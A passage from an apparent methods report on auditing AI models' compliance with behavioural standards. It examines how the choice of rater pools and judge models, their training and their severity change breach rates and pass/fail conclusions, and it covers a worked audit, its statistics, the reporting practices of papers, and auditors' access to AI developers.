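Systems based on large language models moved most in the rankings. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development against the same judgments have fitted some systems to the original assessors' interpretation of the queries. The same could happen to an AI model trained on verdicts from its developer's own raters. It might rank above its competitors with those raters but lose that advantage with a new pool.

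Larger differences in expertise had more effect. Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, compared experts who had written the search topics, experts who had not, and assessors who were neither experts nor authors. The three groups agreed little about individual documents, and the systems' scores and rankings differed slightly but consistently depending on which group judged. Bailey and colleagues concluded that the non-experts might not be able to replace the other groups. However, *Further Insights on Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments* (2018) points out that the non-experts judged 50 topics and the topic authors only 33, so some of the difference between those two groups may have come from the topics.

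These results are less reassuring for audits than they seem. In Voorhees's experiment, different assessors judged different topics, so their personal readings could cancel out in a system's average score. A convention shared by a whole pool of raters would not cancel out this way. An auditor can still borrow the method of recalculating a result from many combinations of raters, but each recalculation should draw all its raters from one pool. Mixing pools response by response would average away the difference between pools that the auditor wants to measure.

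### Rankings of language models

Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, found even more stable rankings in a test of reasoning. Five language models graded 53 test-takers' answers to 820 problems. Nearly all the test-takers were language models at different levels of reasoning effort. The judges' average scores differed by up to 8.2 percentage points. But when Patel and colleagues estimated each test-taker's ability separately from each judge's scores, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.996. The top eight moved by at most three places from one judge to another, and no test-taker moved by more than five.

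How stable the results are depends on the conclusion drawn from them. Different judges could easily have changed which models met a raw pass mark, since a shift of 8.2 points is enough to move many models across it. The five judges also disagreed about first place. Two chose GPT-5.4 Pro at its highest reasoning level, one chose the same model at the level below, and two chose a group of skilled people working with AI. The correlation could still be 0.996 because most of the test-takers were far apart in ability, while those at the top were close together.

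The problems also had definite answers, which the judges could see. Agreement was lowest on more subjective categories. The judges' average kappa was 0.68 for problems about following constraints, for example, compared with 0.87 for quantitative reasoning. Verdicts about tact would probably be even less stable.

Ahmed and colleagues tested compliance with behavioural standards more directly in their SpecEval audit, using one judge model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When each company's judge scored that company's models against its own standard, compliance was 0.816 for Anthropic, 0.759 for OpenAI and 0.64 for Google. Averaging the verdicts of all three judges produced similar scores, so the gap between Anthropic and Google did not depend on each company supplying its own judge.

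For each company's standard, Ahmed and colleagues also calculated each judge's offset, which is how far its average verdict lies from the mean of the three judges. Other audits could report such offsets so that readers can see how much a pass would depend on the judge. But Ahmed and colleagues averaged the offsets over all the models tested, so they show how severe a judge is overall, not whether it favours particular models. An auditor who wants to rank models also needs an offset for each combination of judge and model.

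### Why severity matters more for pass marks

A convention that adds the same number of breaches to every model leaves their ranking intact, but it can change which of them pass. Suppose a lenient pool of raters finds breach rates of 3%, 4% and 7% in three models, and a stricter pool adds two percentage points to each. If the pass mark is fixed at "under 5%", two models pass with the lenient pool and none passes with the strict one.

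The ranking can change too if some models produce more borderline responses than others. In this invented example, both pools would put the individual responses in the same order from mildest to harshest, and differ only in where they draw the line:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear breaches | 2% | 4% |
| Borderline responses | 6% | 1% |
| Breach rate in the lenient pool | 2% | 4% |
| Breach rate in the strict pool | 8% | 5% |

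The lenient pool counts only clear breaches and ranks Model A first. The strict pool also counts borderline responses and ranks Model B first. An auditor should therefore compare the rankings even if the pools seem to differ only in severity.

#### Replacing a judge between audits

The same problem arises when an auditor repeats an audit with new raters. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) points out that a changed score is then ambiguous, because a new judge can score the same responses differently. If a developer reports fewer breaches this year than last but used a different rater pool, it has not shown that its model improved. To check whether the new raters account for the drop, the auditor can ask them to rate a sample of last year's responses.

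Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured what happens when a newer version of a model replaces an older one as judge. Three pairs of models scored research proposals in machine learning, and Zhang and Yang compared the 30% that each version scored highest. Running the same version twice also changes the selection, so the last column counts only the turnover beyond that:

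| Change of judge | Average shift in scores (standard deviations) | Turnover in the top 30% | Turnover beyond a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The change of version affected Gemma's selection the most, although its average score moved least, by an amount that could be zero. The new version scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher, and these shifts largely cancelled out in the average. Mistral's new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each. An auditor who compared only average scores would have misunderstood both changes.

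A judge can also become stricter without losing its ability to tell good work from bad. GPT-5.5 separated sound proposals from flawed ones nearly as well as GPT-5.4, but it was 0.73 standard deviations stricter in the larger comparison. As a result, the two versions' scores fell on opposite sides of a fixed cut-off for 33% of the proposals. Zhang and Yang reduced this to 19% by adjusting the scores for the difference in strictness.

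Patel and colleagues likewise subtract each judge's average leniency before they estimate ability. Their correction works only for the five judges they calibrated, and it sets the zero point at the average of those five. The choice of zero point doesn't affect a ranking, since every model gets the same adjustment, but it largely decides which models reach a pass mark. Agreement among raters can't show how severe the standard should be.

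### A worked audit

The following audit is invented. A developer says that its model breaks the rule about needless harshness in fewer than 5% of responses. The auditor collects 400 responses and gives them to two pools. One has the developer's guidelines and training, and an outside trainer prepared the other using only the published standard. A majority vote settles each pool's verdict on each response:

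| | Independent pool: breach | Independent pool: compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer-trained pool: breach** | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| **Developer-trained pool: compliant** | 15 | 371 | 386 |
| **Total** | 26 | 374 | 400 |

The two pools of raters agree on 382 of the 400 responses (95.5%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53. But the developer-trained pool finds breaches in 14 responses (3.5%) and the independent pool in 26 (6.5%), so the model passes only with the developer-trained pool.

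#### The uncertainty in each rate

If the claim concerns the model's behaviour in general, the 400 responses are only a sample. A Wilson interval gives a range for the underlying rate and, unlike the simplest formula, works well when the rate is close to zero. For an observed rate p in n responses, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This gives 2.1% to 5.8% for the developer-trained pool and 4.5% to 9.4% for the independent pool. Both intervals include the 5% pass mark, so neither pool's verdicts show whether the underlying rate is below it. With 400 responses, a pool would have to find 11 or fewer breaches for the whole interval to lie below 5%, and 29 or more for it to lie above.

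#### The difference between the pools

The two intervals overlap, but because both pools judged the same responses, the auditor can look directly at the 18 on which they differ:

difference = (15 − 3) / 400 = 3.0 percentage points

standard error = √(15 + 3 − (15 − 3)²/400) / 400 = 4.2 / 400 = 1.05 percentage points

The 95% interval is 3.0 ± 1.96 × 1.05, or about 0.9 to 5.1 points. If each pool had judged a separate set of 400 responses and found the same rates, the interval would have run from about 0 to 6.0, and the auditor could barely have detected a difference.

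The exact McNemar test, which Yang and colleagues use to compare judges on shared items, asks how surprising the 15–3 split is. If the pools were equally strict, each of the 18 responses would be as likely to fall on one side as the other, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least this uneven is:

2 × (1 + 18 + 153 + 816) / 2¹⁸ ≈ 0.008

The numbers in brackets count the ways 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the 18 could fall on the less common side. The test assumes responses are independent, so it would overstate the evidence if many came from nearly identical prompts.

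#### What the auditor may conclude

The independent pool found more breaches, and the pass does not survive the change of raters. Only the developer-trained pool stayed within the limit of 19 breaches for these 400 responses. The auditor can't conclude from this that the model's underlying breach rate is above 5%, or that the independent pool was right. The pools may have read the standard differently, and the table doesn't show which reading is better.

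Averaging the two rates doesn't help, because the average is exactly 5.0%, which would fail a limit of "under 5%" and pass one of "at most 5%". More responses would not resolve the conflict either. If the rates stayed the same in 1,200 responses, the intervals would narrow to 2.6–4.7% and 5.2–8.0%, so the model would clearly pass with one pool of raters and clearly fail with the other.

The auditor should next examine the 15 responses that only the independent pool called breaches. If most of them predict failure and the developer's guidelines permit such predictions, the report can give the rate as 3.5% under the developer's interpretation and 6.5% under the outside trainer's.

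### Choosing the conclusion and the tolerance in advance

An auditor who has already seen the verdicts can nearly always find some conclusion that survived. In the worked audit, the developer could point to the 95.5% agreement, or to the fact that both rates are below 10%. Before any pool begins rating, the auditor should therefore write down:

- the claim to be tested, and whether it concerns only the test responses or the model's behaviour in general
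- how to combine several raters' verdicts and how to count "ambiguous"
- how large a change in the result would still count as survival
- which raters or responses to exclude, and on what grounds
- what to report if the pools disagree.

How much change is acceptable depends on the claim. For a pass mark, the natural requirement is that the model passes with every pool of raters meant to test the claim. For a breach rate, the auditor might accept a change of one percentage point. For a ranking, the auditor could require that the same model stays in first place, or that every pair of models differing by more than two points stays in the same order.

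Without a rule for disagreements, the developer may be tempted to ask for another opinion only when its model fails. *Rating, Judges and Fairness* describes a similar practice in examinations, where a performance just below the pass mark may get a second rating and the higher of the two counts. This protects candidates from harsh examiners, but it also passes more candidates who should fail. A model with a 50% chance of passing with any one pool of raters would have a 75% chance if it had to pass with only one of two independent pools. A developer that sends narrow failures to a second pool should therefore do the same with narrow passes.

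#### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the independent pool in the worked audit had found 20 breaches, 8 of which the developer-trained pool also found. The pools would again differ on 18 responses, but the split would be 12–6. The exact McNemar test would give p = 0.24, so the difference would not be significant. But 20 out of 400 is 5.0%, so the model would still fail a limit of "under 5%".

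A non-significant result means that pools with equal severity could have produced the data, but pools with quite different severity might have produced them too, especially in a small sample. Yang and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy between successive versions of one company's model, but they warn readers not to conclude from this that new releases bring no meaningful gains.

To show that a rate has survived, the auditor needs evidence that any change is smaller than the tolerance. The usual method is an equivalence test, which requires the 90% interval for the difference to lie entirely within the tolerated range. In the example with 20 breaches, the interval runs from −0.2 to 3.2 percentage points, so the auditor could not claim that the rate survived if the tolerance were one point, or even three.

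Auditors have to set the tolerance before seeing the results, because afterwards they could always choose a range wide enough to contain the interval. Zhang and Yang did not set tolerances in advance, so they say only that their equivalence results rule out effects above a certain size, and do not claim to have shown that the judges were equivalent.

Demonstrating a small difference takes many responses. If two pools have the same underlying breach rate, the number needed for an 80% chance of success is roughly:

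n = 8.6 × share of responses on which the pools differ / tolerance²

In the worked audit, the pools differ on 4.5% of responses. A tolerance of two percentage points would require about 960 responses, and a tolerance of one point about 3,900. An auditor who can't have that many responses rated can still report the interval and say that the audit did not establish whether the rate survives a change of raters.

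### A combined design

The worked audit shows that the result depends on the raters but leaves the cause open. Adding two more pools helps to explain it. All four judge the same responses, and the last pool judges whether a response is acceptable, because raters who have not read the standard can measure approval but not compliance. In the table, "pass" means that a pool's breach rate, or rate of unacceptable responses, is under the limit:

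| | Developer-trained | Independently trained | Published standard only | Fully blind | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the raters receive** | Published standard, developer guidelines and the developer's training | Published standard and an outside trainer's materials | Published standard and practice with the form | Practice with the form | |
| **Possible results** | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | The pass survives all the changes, though the pools may share an error. |
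| | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | The model follows the standard, but people often dislike the responses. |
| | Pass | Pass | Fail | Either | Training probably draws attention to something in the standard that untrained readers miss. |
| | Pass | Fail | Fail | Either | The pass depends on the developer's guidelines or training. |
| | Pass | Fail | Pass | Either | The outside trainer may have added a strict convention. |
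| | Fail | Pass | Pass | Either | The developer's interpretation is stricter than other readings of the standard. |
| | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | The model breaks the standard in ways that people usually accept. |
| | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | The failure survives all the changes. |

These readings are starting points, and they assume that each pool's result is clear. If a claim concerns the model's behaviour in general, the auditor should record a pool's result as undecided when its interval includes the limit. Rates of 4.9% in one pool and 5.1% in another fall on different sides of the limit, but the difference is too small to be a reason to suspect a convention. The auditor should therefore calculate the paired difference between pools, and their cross-replication reliability, before trying to explain a pattern.

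Some results call for another pool of raters. If only the developer-trained pool passes the model, new raters who learn the developer's guidelines from an outside trainer can show whether the guidelines are the likely cause. If only the independently trained pool fails it, new raters taught by a second outside trainer can show whether the result depends on who gave the training.

#### The shared set of responses

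The responses should be a random sample of those that the audit's claim covers. Deliberately chosen cases are useful for exploring disagreements but can give a misleading estimate of their effect. For example, Zhang and Yang's Gemma judge seemed 0.30 standard deviations stricter than its predecessor on a small set of selected proposals, but only 0.11 stricter on the larger pool.

Giving the additional pools a smaller random sample would save money, but the sample would contain few breaches. At a breach rate of 5%, 100 responses would include only about five. As in duplicate adjudication, the auditor can instead combine the most informative responses, here all those that the developer-trained pool flagged, with a weighted random sample of the rest. That sample has to be fairly large, because a pool that applies a stricter reading will find most of its extra breaches among the unflagged responses.

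#### How many raters each pool needs

The intervals in the worked audit allow for the choice of responses but not for the choice of raters. Suppose raters with the same training have breach rates that vary with a standard deviation of two percentage points. For a difference between the average rates of two pools, this adds a standard error of:

2 × √(2 / number of raters in each pool)

With four raters in each pool, the standard error from the choice of raters is 1.4 points. Combined with the 1.05 points from the choice of responses, it widens the 95% interval from 3.0 ± 2.1 to about 3.0 ± 3.5, which includes zero. With ten raters in each pool, the interval is about 3.0 ± 2.7, which excludes zero. Four raters per pool may therefore be enough to detect a large difference but not one of this size. The auditor can estimate the variation between raters in a pilot and use it to choose how many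 raters to recruit.

Asking one model for several verdicts is not equivalent to adding raters. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, a small Qwen model chose correctly in 46.3% of cases with one vote and 48.2% when taking the majority of five votes, because it usually repeated its mistakes.

If each pool later adjudicates its own disagreements, the auditor should test the conclusion with both the original and the final verdicts.

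#### When every pool agrees

Even a unanimous pass, the strongest result the design can produce, may reflect an error that all the pools share. Ahmed and colleagues found an example of judges reading a rule the same way. Under the Model Spec, models should help prevent imminent harm, but also offer only generic advice and a disclaimer. When several models explained how to perform CPR in one emergency, the judges marked them as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues thought the judges had followed the wording too narrowly and missed the rule's purpose.

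Raters may also agree because they overlook differences that matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested whether model judges kept their verdicts after irrelevant edits and changed them after small edits that affected the quality being judged. Judges that scored 0.945 for ignoring irrelevant edits scored 0.319 for noticing relevant ones.

An auditor can run a similar test by taking compliant responses and adding one sentence that plainly breaks the rule, such as a gratuitous insult to the novelist. The auditor should mix the altered responses in with the real ones, show each rater only one version of any response, and leave the altered ones out of the breach rate. If a pool of raters passes many of the altered responses, a low breach rate from that pool is weak evidence that the model complies.

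## What evaluations report and what auditors can obtain

An outsider can apply the four checks to a published evaluation only if it reports how the raters trained and how well they agreed at each stage. Two large surveys show how often papers in natural language processing report this. Most of these papers are not audits, but audits of AI behaviour rely on similar raters, manuals and agreement figures.

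### Two surveys of reporting

Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. In 298 of them, people had labelled or written the text. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers that appeared between 2018 and 2025.

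| Share that reported | Dataset papers (2024 study) | Annotation tasks (2026 survey) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 52% | 40% |
| Rater training | 18% | 19% |
| Guidelines | 60% | 34% |
| How they settled disagreements | 54% | 24% |
| Agreement before training | Not recorded | Not recorded |

The 40% and 24% are calculated from counts in the 2026 survey's appendix. Both shares include tasks with a single annotator, which have no disagreements to measure or settle. The 54% covers only datasets with labels. The two figures for guidelines differ partly because Klie and colleagues counted any paper that described its labelling scheme or showed its interface, while Kunilovskaya and colleagues required enough material for someone else to repeat the work. An auditor needs the stricter standard, but it is hard to judge whether a paper meets it. When two people tried, their agreement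 (alpha) was only 0.33.

Neither survey can show how often researchers measure agreement before training annotators. Klie and colleagues recorded which agreement measure each paper used and its value. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also recorded whether annotators were trained, but not whether the agreement figure came before or after training. Their data could list a pilot study with its own agreement figure as a separate task without marking it as earlier.

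Reporting has improved. The share of tasks with reported training rose from 13% in 2018–2021 to 21% in 2022–2025, and the share with usable guidelines doubled from 20% to 40%. But compared with projects that built datasets, evaluations of model output, the work closest to an audit, more often left out who the annotators were, how they were trained and how the researchers controlled quality.

Both surveys acknowledge that researchers may have taken steps they didn't report. Some reported steps can raise agreement by selecting which annotators or items to keep. Klie and colleagues found that 39 papers had dropped annotators whose work was poor and 29 had filtered out items on which annotators disagreed. None of the papers gave a confidence interval for its agreement figure.

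### A 95% pass mark for annotators

Even a paper that reports training, agreement and adjudication may support a narrower claim than its agreement figure suggests. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on protecting systems in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. Working in pairs, 32 annotators sorted 118 papers into categories by what each study measured. All 32 had first passed a test of 100 practice items, scoring between 95% and 98% against a pass mark of 95%. The pairs agreed on 89.8% of the papers before adjudication, a kappa of 0.8672.

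This is good evidence that people who can reproduce the project's answers on practice items also apply its categories consistently to real papers, but it is little evidence about how anyone else would apply them. Two people who each match an answer key on 97% of items must agree with each other on at least 94% of them, so the test ensured high agreement on the practice items before the main work began. Agreement on the real papers was lower, probably because they were harder.

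The labels that Liu and colleagues released are also partly reconstructed. If their log contained no disagreement about an item, they filled in both annotators' labels from the final consensus, so an unlogged disagreement would count as agreement. The published percentages imply 12 logged disagreements, and counting each unlogged one would lower kappa by about 0.01. The calibration files remain confidential, so outsiders cannot check the test scores that the coordinator reported.

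The figure also depends on which decision it describes. Before they reached the 118 papers, the annotators read 824 in full to decide which belonged in the review, and kappa for that decision was 0.64. The paper also gives a median kappa of 0.94 across all its released fields, but 15 of these are free-text fields whose kappa is 1.00 only because they contain the agreed text. The median for the 14 strictly categorical fields was 0.87.

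### A model judge and people with the same rubric

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is much closer to an audit of AI behaviour. They wrote a code for how chatbots should treat people, which rules out, for example, more flattery than a polite human would offer. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged whether responses from 26 models broke the code. To validate this judge, six people labelled 90 responses, with two people labelling each one. Kappa was 0.76 between the people and 0.71 between the people and the judge.

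With so few responses, the first figure has a standard error of about 0.07, so the judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. But the people and the judge used the same rubric, which Huang and colleagues had revised repeatedly until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading of each requirement. The comparison therefore supports using the model in place of a person who has the rubric. To find out whether the rubric matches what people take the code to mean, the researchers would also need raters who have read only the code.

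A pooled kappa can hide disagreement on a single requirement. In a second study, with 20 responses for each of nine requirements, overall kappa was 0.73 between people and 0.65 between people and the judge. But on flattery, people agreed with each other on 90% of responses, while the judge agreed with them on only 70%. People evidently shared an understanding of excessive praise that the judge did not apply.

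Huang and colleagues also tested whether their conclusions held with different judges, which few evaluations do. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the same responses with the same rubric. The rankings of models hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.96, and all three judges put the same two models at the top. The violation rates changed much more. GPT-5.4 was stricter than Claude towards every model, by 2 to 13 percentage points. For instance, Claude found that Claude Opus 5.5 broke the code in 28.5% of checks, while GPT-5.4 found that it did so in 41.2%.

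With Claude and Gemini as judges, newer models had improved least on the requirement to disclose that they are AI, but GPT-5.4's verdicts did not support this finding. Huang and colleagues advise against directly comparing violation rates from different judges.

### Workflows designed for high agreement

Some projects revise their guidelines until annotators agree. For *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, two annotators labelled a pilot set separately, then the team reviewed their disagreements and refined the guideline. The team repeated the pilot until agreement was stable. On the main data, agreement between the annotators, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.75 on one criterion and 0.71 on the other.

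This approach is sensible when the aim is consistent labels. A legal publisher that trains a model to cite cases wants it to learn one citation policy, and contradictory labels would teach it several. Less label noise also lets an evaluator detect smaller differences between models with the same number of items. If the publisher is entitled to choose the policy, it doesn't matter that other experts might have chosen differently. High agreement then shows that the annotators can follow the policy, which is what the publisher needs to know.

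The same figure is misleading when an audit cites it as evidence about a public standard, because the revisions may have added conventions that are not in the standard. Repeating the pilot also makes a high figure more likely to occur by chance.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reduces the role of chance by fixing the number of rounds in advance. Two annotators judged 120 episodes of AI agents, then met once to discuss the criteria. On the criterion with low agreement, raw agreement rose from 0.65 before the meeting to 0.74 after it. The paper reports both figures and states that no further rounds were held to reach a target. Kappa was still only 0.31 after the meeting, so a workflow that required high agreement would have continued with more rounds.

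### Evidence that projects already collect

Many projects collect some of the data for these checks during their normal work but don't keep or publish all of it. *RoboJudge* (2026), which tests models as judges of AI-generated robot videos, reports agreement for each of four training rounds. Exact agreement on a five-point scale rose from 33% to 53%. In the main task, though, the second annotator reviewed the first one's completed labels, so the finished dataset contains no pairs of independent verdicts to compare with the training rounds.

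*RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of content moderation, excludes its calibration examples from the agreement it reports. This keeps items that annotators have discussed from inflating that figure. But if the annotators first labelled those examples separately, the paper could also have reported how often they agreed before the discussion.

Some rater training leaves almost no record. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three raters scored five practice sessions separately, then met with a moderator and agreed on how to interpret ambiguous parts of the rubric. The meeting produced only informal notes and did not change the rubric's wording.

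A second pool of annotators can be as small as the one in *ShiJianBench*, where two people who had not helped develop the guideline labelled 30 episodes, with agreement of 0.90 and 0.78 on the two criteria. These figures seem to measure the newcomers' agreement with each other. Comparing their labels with the original annotators' labels for the same episodes would have measured cross-pool agreement without new ratings, but it would have tested only whether other people can apply the finished guideline.

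### What auditors need from developers

An auditor who wants to run all four checks on a developer's evaluation needs more than its final labels:

| What the auditor needs | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The responses that the developer's raters judged | Comparing pools on the same items |
| Each rater's verdicts from before adjudication | Calculating agreement and testing the conclusion |
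| Verdicts from before training | Comparing agreement before and after |
| The developer guidelines | Finding the ruling behind a disagreement |
| Training materials and records of sessions | Repeating the training with an outside trainer and finding unwritten rulings |
| Freedom to publish | Reporting that a pass depends on the developer's raters |

Anthropic (2026) reports in *An update on independent evaluators* that in late 2026 it gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

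*Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

The White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, is less specific about access. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Hiring an auditor does not by itself give the auditor the raters' original verdicts or the right to publish a comparison.

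METR's terms at Anthropic probably come closest to what the checks require, since someone with an employee's access could ask for manuals and raw labels. But a contractor may hold the labels, or nobody may have kept the verdicts from before training. At OpenAI, the assessors could obtain rating data only if their agreed scope covered it.

Redactions are especially a problem for the guideline-blind comparison. A developer may regard its guidelines as confidential, in which case the auditor could report that a pass depends on them but could not show readers which ruling is responsible. Before starting, the auditor and developer could agree to always publish the breach rate from each pool and the table of disagreements, and agree on how the report may paraphrase a confidential ruling.

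All these arrangements concern the auditor's independence from the developer. An independent auditor may still use raters who learned the developer's conventions, or train new raters with the developer's manual. No AI auditing standard or proposal appears to require raters who haven't had the developer's training. The two surveys don't recommend a second pool of raters either, although Klie and colleagues urge researchers to publish each annotator's labels alongside the adjudicated ones. The accord's minimum standards for internal controls, due by 31 January 2027, could at least require companies to keep each annotator's labels.

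An auditor with little access can collect responses and ask the developer to have its raters judge them. The developer returns each rater's verdicts but doesn't have to disclose its guidelines, and the auditor compares the verdicts with those of other pools of raters. The raters might take special care if they knew about the test, so the developer would have to mix the responses into their ordinary work.

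### The cost of more pools

Suppose that the main pool judges 400 responses, as in the worked audit, with three raters for each response. This takes 1,200 ratings. A second pool of the same size doubles the number, and a third triples it. A smaller extra pool could instead judge every response once and 100 of them a second time, which adds 500 ratings. The hours below assume three minutes per rating:

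| Pools | Ratings | Added cost | Hours of rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pool only | 1,200 | | 60 |
| One full extra pool | 2,400 | 100% | 120 |
| Two full extra pools | 3,600 | 200% | 180 |
| One small extra pool | 1,700 | 42% | 85 |
| Two small extra pools | 2,200 | 83% | 110 |

These figures exclude recruitment and practice, and an independently trained pool also needs someone to write its training materials and teach it. Expert raters can be expensive. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that annotating 72 tasks at least twice and adjudicating the results cost €6,300 in staff time, about €44 per annotation. But each annotation required searching a research paper for 26 pieces of information, which takes much longer than judging one reply.

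The small pool is less precise than a full one. Suppose single verdicts from the two pools differ on 8% of responses, and each pool has ten raters whose breach rates vary with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference between the pools' breach rates is then about ±3.3 points. An audit with a small pool would miss a true gap of three points, like the one in the worked audit, more than half the time. A small pool is better suited to finding large differences, such as when a guideline halves a breach rate of 20%.

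Having three raters judge each of 150 responses would take about as many ratings. If those responses included all 14 that the main pool had flagged and a random sample of the rest, the interval would be slightly wider, at about ±3.7 points. An auditor with a fixed budget should therefore usually cover more responses and collect fewer ratings for each.

#### The cheapest useful version

For most audits, the best first addition is a small guideline-blind pool that has read the published standard. It needs no trainer, and the auditor can recruit it without seeing the developer guidelines. The cheapest useful version has four steps:

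1. Before training or discussion, the main pool's raters separately judge a set of practice responses. The auditor keeps these verdicts for the minimum before-and-after report.
2. Ten guideline-blind raters share the 400 responses, so that each response receives one verdict. They judge 100 responses a second time, including all those that the main pool flagged, with a different rater each time. The auditor weights these 100 responses when estimating agreement within the pool.
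3. The auditor recalculates the conclusion from the new pool's verdicts, using a tolerance set in advance. The comparison uses individual verdicts from both pools, because a majority vote can give a different breach rate from the same raters.
4. If the conclusion changes, or the interval is too wide to tell, the auditor publishes both results and looks for the rulings behind the disagreements. An independently trained third pool, as in the combined design, can then help to explain the difference, but its verdicts should not replace the guideline-blind result.
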